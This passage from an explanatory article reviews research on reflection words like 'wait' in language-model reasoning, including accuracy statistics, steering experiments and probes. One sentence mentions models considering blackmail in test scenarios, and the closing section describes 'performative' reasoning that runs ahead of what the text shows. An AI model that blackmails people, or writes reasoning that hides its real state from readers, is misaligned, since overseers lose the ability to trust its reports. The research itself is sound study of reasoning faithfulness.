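| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base model | 13.5% | 29.4% | 37 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | zero-RL | 16.0% | 54.0% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-S1 | fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces | 27.3% | 27.9% | 740 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | fine-tuned on R1's traces | 56.2% | 22.8% | 1,055 |

The dramatic figure for Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained, comes from 4 right answers out of 25. Zhang and colleagues credit the reversal in the last row to fine-tuning on good reasoning traces, but the token limit may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues' scores for the same distilled model on the same tests, weighted by the number of problems, average about 35% with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 59% with 8,000. Zhang and colleagues measured 45%, so they probably cut off many of its responses. A distilled model often double-checks after reaching an answer, so a response cut off before reaching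 one would tend to be wrong and contain no reflection phrases.

### How difficulty creates a gap

Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and reflects far more often on the hard ones:

| Problems | With reflection | Right | Without reflection | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 20 | 19 (95%) | 980 | 882 (90%) |
| 1,000 hard | 300 | 75 (25%) | 700 | 140 (20%) |
| All 2,000 | 320 | 94 (29%) | 1,680 | 1,022 (61%) |

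Responses that contain reflection are 5 points more accurate than those that don't on both easy and hard problems. When the two groups of problems are pooled, however, responses with reflection are 32 points less accurate, because 94% of them are on hard problems, compared with 42% of the responses without reflection. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Differences in difficulty can also bias the comparison in favor of reflection. Most of the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues tested reflected more on easy tests than on hard ones, so pooling those tests would make reflection look better than it is. The comparison therefore has to be between responses to the same problem.

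### A million responses

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro carried out a much larger comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. In separate runs, they also trained the smallest model on cryptic crosswords and on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks around a grid to free a car. They tested the small model at 20 checkpoints and four temperatures, with eight responses each time to 500 mathematics problems, 130 crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour boards. This gave 723,200 responses, and the two larger models added 320,000.

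They looked for reasoning shifts, meaning an explicit cue together with a real change of plan, and found them in 6.31% of all responses. They reserved the term "aha moment" for something stricter. A problem has one at a given checkpoint if it meets three conditions:

1. **Prior failures:** at every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. **Prior stability:** at every earlier checkpoint, the share of its responses to the problem that contained a shift was below δ₂.
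3. **Performance gain:** at this checkpoint, (accuracy of responses with a shift) − (accuracy of all responses) > δ₃.

Very few cases qualified. In mathematics, at most 0.57% of the small model's problem-checkpoint pairs did, using the thresholds that a search selected for each temperature.

The definition makes aha moments rare. Once a model regularly solves a problem, that problem can no longer qualify, even if the model still solves it by changing its approach partway through. The third condition is also easy to meet by luck, because each estimate is based on eight responses. In all five mathematics examples that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print, only one of the eight responses was right, and it was also the only one that contained a shift. That counts as a gain of 87.5 points. In one of these examples, the model has to find an angle in a hexagon and gets −40°. It then writes that an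 angle should be positive and answers 40, which is right, but it may only have dropped the minus sign.

Ordinary shifts were common enough to compare. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of the responses with a shift were right, against 16.44% of those without. The results for each kind of problem look quite different:

| Model and test | Responses with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without |
|---|---|---|---|
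| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

The small model solved about 75 Rush Hour boards in 320,000 attempts, so nothing it wrote could have made much difference there. Yet about 83% of its shifts occur in Rush Hour, which makes this a more extreme version of the worked example. If shifts had made no difference within mathematics, crosswords or Rush Hour, pooling the three would still have given accuracies of about 5.1% with a shift and 16.2% without, which accounts for 11 points of the observed 14-point gap. Without Rush Hour, the accuracies are 15.0% with a shift and 27.9% without.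 That gap is still large, and nearly all of it comes from mathematics.

Shifts seem to help only on crosswords, possibly because the model copies a correction from its prompt. The prompt includes a worked example with the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", in which the solver tries a wrong reading, rethinks it and arrives at INSOLE. The same clue is in the test. In a response that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print, the model repeats the example's correction almost word for word, and this counts as a shift. The model answered this clue 640 times over the study, and only about 200 correct crossword answers contained a shift, so copying could account for a good part of the advantage.

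### Comparing responses to the same problem

To control for difficulty, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro fitted a regression that gives every problem its own baseline accuracy. The small model's gap in mathematics shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, Qwen2.5-7B's from 37.9 to 8.3, and Llama's from 17.6 to 5.3. The crossword advantage fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which chance could explain. Some of the shrinkage may come from the method, because the average includes problems the model always or never solves, where a shift can hardly matter. At a temperature of 0.7, they found no sign that shifts became helpful later in training.

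Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, reached a similar result with ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions 16 times. A language model labelled each passage as progress or review, meaning checking, restating or undoing earlier work. The researchers calculated the share of each response that was review and subtracted the average for that question to remove differences between questions.

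For most of the models, responses with more review than usual for the question were less likely to be correct. Claude 3.7 was an exception in mathematics, where its responses with more review were more accurate. The negative link was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems. Results on easier ones were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models did better with more review.

Part of the accuracy gap therefore remains when the problem is the same. But responses to the same problem also differ in whether they are on track when reflection begins. Suppose a model answers one problem 100 times, and by the halfway point 60 responses are on track and 40 contain a serious mistake. The model reflects in 6 of the 60 and in 20 of the 40, where signs of the mistake prompt the reflection. Reflection corrects 6 of those 20 responses and never makes an on-track response go wrong. No mistake is corrected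 without reflection.

| State at the halfway point | With reflection | Right | Without reflection | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 6 | 6 | 54 | 54 |
| Already wrong | 20 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 12 (46%) | 74 | 54 (73%) |

Reflection raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 66% and did no harm, but the responses that contain it are 27 points less accurate than those without it. Controlling for the problem can't remove this gap, because all 100 responses are to the same problem. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, because sicker patients are more likely to take it.

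An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that a failed attempt can lower a model's accuracy even after the model abandons it. They took wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and found where the model had tried an approach and abandoned it. They cut each response off after the failed attempt and had the model continue eight times, then repeated this with the failed attempt deleted. For the last failed attempt in R1's responses, 9.7% of continuations were right with the attempt left in and 23.8% with it removed. In the other three comparisons, removing the attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

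Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt still influences the model after it backtracks. If so, a response that backtracks starts its new approach at a disadvantage, and simply comparing the accuracy of responses with and without backtracking makes backtracking look worse than it is. However, they used only responses that ended in a wrong answer, so a typical failed attempt may do less harm than the ones they studied.

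Different ways of detecting reflection give results in the same direction. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted any response with a cue phrase, the small model's accuracy gap in mathematics at a temperature of 0.7 was 4.0 points. When they also required a real change of plan, it was 13.9 points. The stricter test probably selects more responses that were already going wrong, because a change of plan is a stronger sign of a failing plan than a phrase like "let me recheck".

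Some of the remaining gap could exist because reflection lowers accuracy under a tight token limit. The instructions for mathematics capped responses at 750 tokens, and a response that changes course halfway has less room to finish. That would be a reason to raise the limit, and the effect may not occur in a model that can write thousands of tokens.

### The training and the instructions

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". The results fit that description, if a symptom is something that accompanies a problem without necessarily causing it. They also describe shifts as generally harmful to accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these comparisons can support.

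The study is also a poor match for R1-Zero. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro started from models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and training improved them only a little. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 35.0% for the small Qwen model, from 61.6% to 66.4% for the larger one and from 40.2% to 48.4% for Llama. Crossword accuracy rose from 7.7% to 10.0%, and Rush Hour accuracy stayed near zero. By contrast, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 more than quadrupled. If useful reflection develops during training that greatly improves a model, these runs may have been too short or too weak to produce it.

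The models also had instructions to reconsider, whereas DeepSeek deliberately gave its model none. The crossword instructions are to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check fails. The mathematics instructions are to repeat the steps if the model finds an error, and the Rush Hour instructions are to keep going until the answer is correct. A model that follows these instructions will state a change of plan mainly after an error. The instructions therefore create a link between shifts and errors, and make it hard to tell how often the models would have reconsidered without them.

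### The forced second pass

An experiment can avoid much of this bias by making the model reconsider its answer, whether or not it has a reason to. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected a first response, then queried the model again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, the small model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Its accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point on crosswords and hardly changed on Rush Hour.

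The two larger models gave opposite results on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.2. The published counts show how many answers changed in each direction:

| Model | First pass right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
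| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |

If a is the accuracy of the first pass, c the share of wrong answers corrected and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

net change = (1 − a)c − as

The small model corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong at the same rate. Its accuracy rose because about twice as many of its first answers were wrong as right. At those rates, a model that got half its first answers right would have gained nothing, and a more accurate one would have gotten worse. Only Qwen2.5-7B corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it changed right ones to wrong.

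*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a paper on how models use what they know, reports an experiment in which a model gave several candidate answers to each question before reflecting on them. On questions that people had rated as medium difficulty, reflection improved accuracy when most or all of the candidates were wrong. When half or more were right, it often reduced accuracy, with an exception when 75% were right. On easy questions, it helped only when most of the candidates, but not all, were wrong. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since accuracy can't fall when every candidate is wrong or rise when every one is right.

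It would therefore make sense to ask for a second pass only when the first answer is likely to be wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried to identify those cases by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. In mathematics, the small model gained 15.4 points on the fifth of responses with the highest entropy and 5.8 on the rest. But the high-entropy responses were also wrong more often (80% compared with 64%), which left more to correct. In a regression that controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was right, entropy hardly predicted success on the second pass. A smaller test with three other cues found a strong relationship, so the evidence is mixed.

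Luck in sampling can't explain the whole gain. If the second pass were just another draw from the same distribution, answers would change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, but the small model made 50,574 changes from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. However, every second pass that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report included a cue to reconsider, and a second attempt might help without one, for example by giving the model another chance to finish within the token limit or to put its answer in the required format.

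## Does the answer depend on the written check or on the word "wait"?

A model can write a correct check and still give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Researchers test whether a check affects the answer by altering it, regenerating the text from that point, or blocking or inserting the word "wait". Many checks have little effect, and models can often do without words like "wait". But adding "Wait" where a model would otherwise have stopped sometimes helps a lot.

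### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when they alter the numbers in one step of its chain of thought. They treat each sentence as a step and proceed as follows:

1. They take the model's answer after its full chain of thought as the reference, whether or not it is right.
2. They cut the chain off after the step, add "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the reference answer.
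3. They shift the numbers in the step up or down by 1, 2 or 3 and record the probability again.
4. They alter the numbers in all the preceding steps too, and repeat the comparison between the original step and the altered one.

The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two changes in probability, ignoring their signs:

score = ½ × (|change with the preceding steps intact| + |change with the preceding steps altered|)

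When the preceding steps are intact, the change shows whether the model still needs the step. When they are altered, the change shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer despite the unreliable steps before it. The sign of each change doesn't matter because a step that misleads the model still influences it.

Suppose a model has worked out that 17 × 24 = 408 and then writes the check "408 ÷ 24 = 17". Its confidence in 408 might be:

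| Preceding steps | Check as written | Check with altered numbers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score is the average of the two changes, (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The check seems to add almost nothing when the preceding steps are intact, because the multiplication has already given 408. The change is larger when those steps are altered, because the model can still recover 408 from the check. If the model ignored the check completely, both changes and the score would be zero.

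Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if the two changes average half a percentage point or less, a score of at most 0.005. On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, were decorative. The figure was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the eight recent models tested. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps, but not always.

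Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model works out that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", says it will compute the value more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

The scores do carry information about which steps matter. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps and had it answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains of thought shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of a third.)

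Zhao and colleagues also tested whether they could make a model use a check it had ignored. They collected cases in which the preceding steps contained altered numbers, the check was correct, and the model followed the earlier errors to a wrong answer. They then computed a steering direction, as Zhu and colleagues did for reflection, by taking the difference between the model's hidden states for steps that scored at least 0.9 and for steps that scored zero. Adding this direction to the tokens of the ignored check led to the right answer in about 51% of cases at the layer where it worked best.

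In those cases the check contained what the model needed, but the model didn't use it by default, even though it could. General disturbance is an unlikely explanation, given the results of a related test in which the researchers tried to make models follow an altered step that they had ignored. In a 7B Qwen model, the direction succeeded in 50% to 56% of cases, compared with 1.5% to 4% for a random vector of the same size. In a Llama model, the direction succeeded in 14% to 38% of cases.

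### Real checks that score low

A low score means that changing the numbers in a step hardly affects the answer, but the model may still have checked its work. If the earlier steps already make 408 almost certain, a check that confirms it will have little effect on the answer while those steps are intact, however good the check is. The comparison with altered earlier steps is meant to detect such checks, but it works only if the alteration removes the answer from the earlier text.

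In one of the paper's examples, the answer probably didn't depend on the written check. Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the preceding steps were also altered. But "cot x" contains no numbers, so it remains in the preceding steps even after every number in them has changed. The model could copy the answer from those steps in all four conditions, so the check would score close to zero even if the model had used it.

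The altered check in this example also looks like typing errors. The numerator of a fraction has changed from 1 to 4, and cos²x has become cos⁴x. A person who found this in an otherwise sound derivation would probably assume a misprint and carry on. A model that likewise detected the errors and disregarded them would give the step a low score, and the score can't distinguish it from a model that never used the check.

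Zhao and colleagues delete sentences without numbers, such as "Let me check that again", instead of altering them, and then make the model answer at once. But any effect such a sentence has on the answer comes through the work that follows it, and forcing an immediate answer prevents the model from doing that work.

These problems make the share of decorative steps look too high, but the cut-off of 0.005 may make it look too low. A steering direction computed from steps that scored up to 0.03 had hardly any effect, which suggests that the models process those steps much like steps that score zero. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe, not a definitive test. The figures for Kimi-K2.6 and the other models are best read as the share of steps that had little effect on an immediate answer.

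### Replacing a sentence and regenerating the rest

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning instead of forcing an early answer. For each sentence in the reasoning, they generated 100 continuations from just after it and 100 from just before it, where the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers in the two sets.

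Their measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart:

importance = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence is kept, and q(a) is the share when the model replaces it. Suppose 80% of continuations are right when the sentence is kept and 50% are right when it is replaced, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

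The researchers applied this to 20 responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard MATH problems. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that made a plan, and those that expressed doubt or backtracked ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"), had more influence on the answer than sentences that calculated, recalled facts or verified an earlier result ("Let me verify"). Planning and doubt were also highly influential in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

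One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20. It then starts to recheck this, and in sentence 13 begins converting the number to decimal. The result is 419,430, which takes 19 bits. The model points out the discrepancy, rechecks both calculations, and explains that the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

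The model's chance of finishing with the right answer fell until sentence 13, when it rose sharply. This is a much better documented aha moment than DeepSeek's, because regenerating the text shows that the change of approach affected the result. A test that forced an immediate answer missed it, because at sentence 13 the model had decided to do the conversion but didn't yet have the answer.

The study covered only sentences written before more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. The reflections that Kang and colleagues counted all come after a first answer, so many of them would probably fall outside this sample. Including them would lower the average importance of checks further, because replacing a sentence can hardly change an answer that nearly every continuation already gives.

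A check can also influence the text that follows without correcting anything. In another problem, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In one response, it answers 89 instead of 90 and then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made several later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. In one of them, the model recounts the 4s in the hundreds place, which it had already counted correctly. Its mistake was in the units place, where it had found 48 instead of 49.

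Bogdan and colleagues also found that the parts of the network that focus on a few earlier sentences attend more to checks than to calculations. So the model does process its checks, even though replacing one seldom changes the answer.

One reason may be that the model writes another check later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by regenerating the text until the content of the removed sentence no longer returns. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's importance only in continuations where its content does not reappear. In scenarios where a model considers blackmail, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important when they were removed only once, but plans mattered more than most when their content was kept out.

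The resilience figures come from the blackmail scenarios, not from checks in mathematics. If a model replaces one deleted check with another, checking as a whole could matter much more than any single check. Applying the resilience measure to checks would show how much more.

### Blocking the words

Developers can prevent a model from writing a word by setting its probability to almost zero at every step. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked 17 words this way, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and "again". They also blocked tokens that contained one of these words, after removing accidents such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh") by hand. Accuracy in mathematics changed only modestly for three large reasoning models:

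| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Responses shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The differences on AIME are too small to mean much. Each year's test has 30 problems, so over five runs, a difference of 2 percentage points is three responses out of 150. The gains on AMC are larger, at 4 to 6 points. The researchers counted responses that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens as wrong, so some of these gains may come from more responses finishing within the limit.

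Blocking the words did more harm on questions with images. Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons (two models on four tests each). Most losses were under 3 points, but Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.5% on EMMA-mini, where its responses also became 60% shorter. Another model lost 1.9 points on one video test and stayed level on a second.

Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did worse as the mathematics got harder. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since the smaller models learned from a stronger model's responses, whereas Qwen3-32B went through reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-32B is also larger, so separating the effect of training from that of size would require comparing two models of the same size, one trained each way.

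Blocking the words didn't stop the models from checking. Qwen3-32B solved one AMC problem under the ban, and it still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it did essentially the same algebra five times.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked more closely at whether checking continues. They tested two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In one condition they blocked a list of words, and in another they only told the model to use formal language and avoid them. As a control, they blocked ordinary words that the model used about as often. These are the accuracies of single responses:

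| Model and test | No change | Told to avoid markers | Markers blocked | Ordinary words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 33.1% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 61.6% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% |
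| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

(BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro cover general reasoning and academic subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.)

Blocking the markers raised accuracy on the two general tests and lowered it on GSM8K. On AIME, the smaller model lost 5 points and the larger one gained about 2. Blocking ordinary words also raised the larger model's scores on the general tests, by 1.2 and 0.7 points, so its gain there can't be due entirely to removing the markers.

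The 4,096-token limit makes these results hard to interpret. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues tested on AIME 2024 needed more than 4,096 tokens, on average, to reach a first candidate answer, so many responses in Yu and colleagues' experiment must have been cut off before reaching one. Under this limit, any change that shortens responses could raise accuracy, even if it removes checks that would have been useful with more room.

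The list of blocked words also includes "I", "we", "let", "using", "consider" and "assume", which are common in any kind of reasoning, and it leaves out "but", "check" and "verify". The experiment therefore tests the effect of a conversational style more than that of reflection markers.

Yu and colleagues also measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. For the 7B model on AIME, blocking the markers raised this share from 48.1% to 58.8%. For the 1.5B model on BIG-Bench Hard, the instruction to avoid them raised it from 64.5% to 81.3%. They conclude that correct reasoning became easier to reach. That may be true on AIME, where lucky guesses are rare, although more responses may have finished within the limit. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions have only a few possible answers, so more varied guessing could also have produced the gain there.

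The clearest result is that when the researchers blocked the words, the 7B model still reflected in nearly all the GSM8K responses where it had reflected before. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each response reflected, meaning that it checked or reconsidered its reasoning. In one response with the words blocked, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem, and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

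Telling the model to avoid the words had a different effect from blocking them. On GSM8K, many of the 7B model's reflective responses lost their reflection, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points, compared with 1.7 under blocking. This fits the idea that the checks matter more than the words, although the instruction also changed the model's style in other ways. The instruction didn't reliably remove the words either, and on MMLU-Pro "wait" sometimes became more frequent.

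When Long and colleagues suppressed the rechecks themselves, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Blocking words such as "wait" often lowers large models' accuracy in mathematics by less than that, probably because the models keep checking in other words.

### Adding "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the reverse and added the word. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces and controlled how long the resulting model, s1-32B, reasoned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same model and explains that the method can shorten or lengthen its reasoning. If the model reaches a token limit, the program inserts the marker that ends its reasoning and makes it answer. If the model is about to stop too early, the program suppresses that marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues from there.

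Adding "Wait" raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two problems. In later experiments reported in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. On most problems the model repeated its earlier answer, and on some it switched back and forth between answers. The study attributes most of the apparent link between longer reasoning and accuracy to the token limit, which lowers accuracy when it cuts reasoning short.

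The largest gains came from models that were not trained to reason at length. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 such models questions with a planted error, such as "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1. In one condition, the error was in the user's message. In the other, the same error was at the start of the model's own response, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

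blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that corrects both equally well has a blind spot of 0, and one that corrects only the user's errors has a blind spot of 1. The average was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. These are the average accuracies on three sets of problems:

| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder mathematics |
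|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"Wait" worked best, though "But" and "However" produced most of the gain. All three words suggest that something is wrong with what came before, and they also stop the model from ending its response. Testing a neutral word, such as "Also", would show how much of the gain comes from simply continuing.

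Some of these models did about as well with "Wait" as reasoning models from the same family. DeepSeek-V3-0324 went from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, went from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it scored with reasoning on.

The test overstates how useful "Wait" would be in practice, because the model's partial response always contains an error and there are no right answers to lose. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro forced a second pass on ordinary responses, Llama-3.1-8B changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

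Planted errors are also easier to correct than a model's own. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the test. Tsui therefore presents the 64.5% figure as a property of the experiment, not as an estimate of how often models miss their errors in ordinary use.

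Tsui links the blind spot to the text used in fine-tuning. In several popular datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contains no correction markers. In two datasets of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170 markers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics.

In a further experiment, Tsui compared a model's hidden states when the error was its own and when it was the user's, and used the difference as a steering direction. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state towards the user's side raised its accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Adding "Wait" also helped but hardly moved the hidden state in that direction, so the word doesn't seem to work by making the model treat its own text as someone else's. Tsui suggests that it draws on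 an association from pretraining, where text after a word like "wait" often reconsiders what came before.

### How a word can be dispensable and still useful

Blocking "wait" matters only where the model was about to write the word, often because something in its reasoning already looks wrong. The apparent error is still in the earlier text, so the model can begin the same check with other words, such as "There must be a mistake". Inserting "wait" affects a point where the model was about to do something else, usually finish, and makes a check likely where it otherwise wouldn't have been.

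Suppose a model reaches 100 points where it has noticed a mismatch and 100 where it is ready to finish, and checks its work this often:

| Point in the response | No change | "Wait" blocked | "Wait" inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch noticed | 90 checks | 85 checks | 90 checks |
| Ready to finish | 5 checks | 5 checks | 70 checks |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 160 |

Blocking the word removes only 5 checks, so the word looks unnecessary. Inserting it adds 65, so it looks powerful. Both results come from the same model, and neither means that "wait" does any checking itself. (Whether a model has in fact noticed a mismatch is a question about its internal activations, which researchers study with probes.)

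Other experiments support the idea that the word influences what the model writes next. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), inserting one "wait" into a response by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B made further uses of the word up to 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. Yet penalising "wait" and seven similar expressions in the same model reduced accuracy only slightly and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens.

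The losses in the smaller Qwen3 models fit this account if those models are worse at starting a check without the blocked words. In the example, blocking might then leave 40 checks instead of 85 at the points where the model has noticed a mismatch, and the missing checks would matter most on hard problems. Wang and colleagues did not count the checks that remained in those models, so this is only a possible explanation.

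The same account may explain why "Wait" helped Tsui's models so much more than it helped s1-32B. Tsui's models rarely reconsidered their answers unprompted, and every answer they had to reconsider contained an error. s1-32B was trained on reasoning traces and usually had a chance to check its work before it tried to stop. Adding "Wait" at that point often just made it repeat a check, and if its answer was already right, any change would make it worse.

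## Do the markers track the model's internal confidence and errors?

When researchers block "wait", a model often starts the same check in other words, so something other than the word probably prompts the check. To find out what, they examine the model's activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one kind of information from them. They also plant errors and count the markers that follow. Markers are more common when the model is less sure of its answer and after an error. But a marker can express real uncertainty without leading to a correction, because the answer was already right or because the model can't fix what is wrong.

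### Answers the text hasn't revealed yet

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut off responses by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at many points and tried to predict the option the model would finally choose, right or wrong. They did this in three ways:

- **Probe:** a classifier read the model's activations up to that point.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers ended the reasoning there and made the model pick an option.
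- **Reader:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the reasoning was heading for, or "N/A" if it found no clear sign.

They used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could tell which option the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all started near chance and improved gradually.

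On one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to R1's eventual answer before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning only that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided, whether or not training rewarded it for doing so.

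To measure the gap, they compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the response:

| Model and test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

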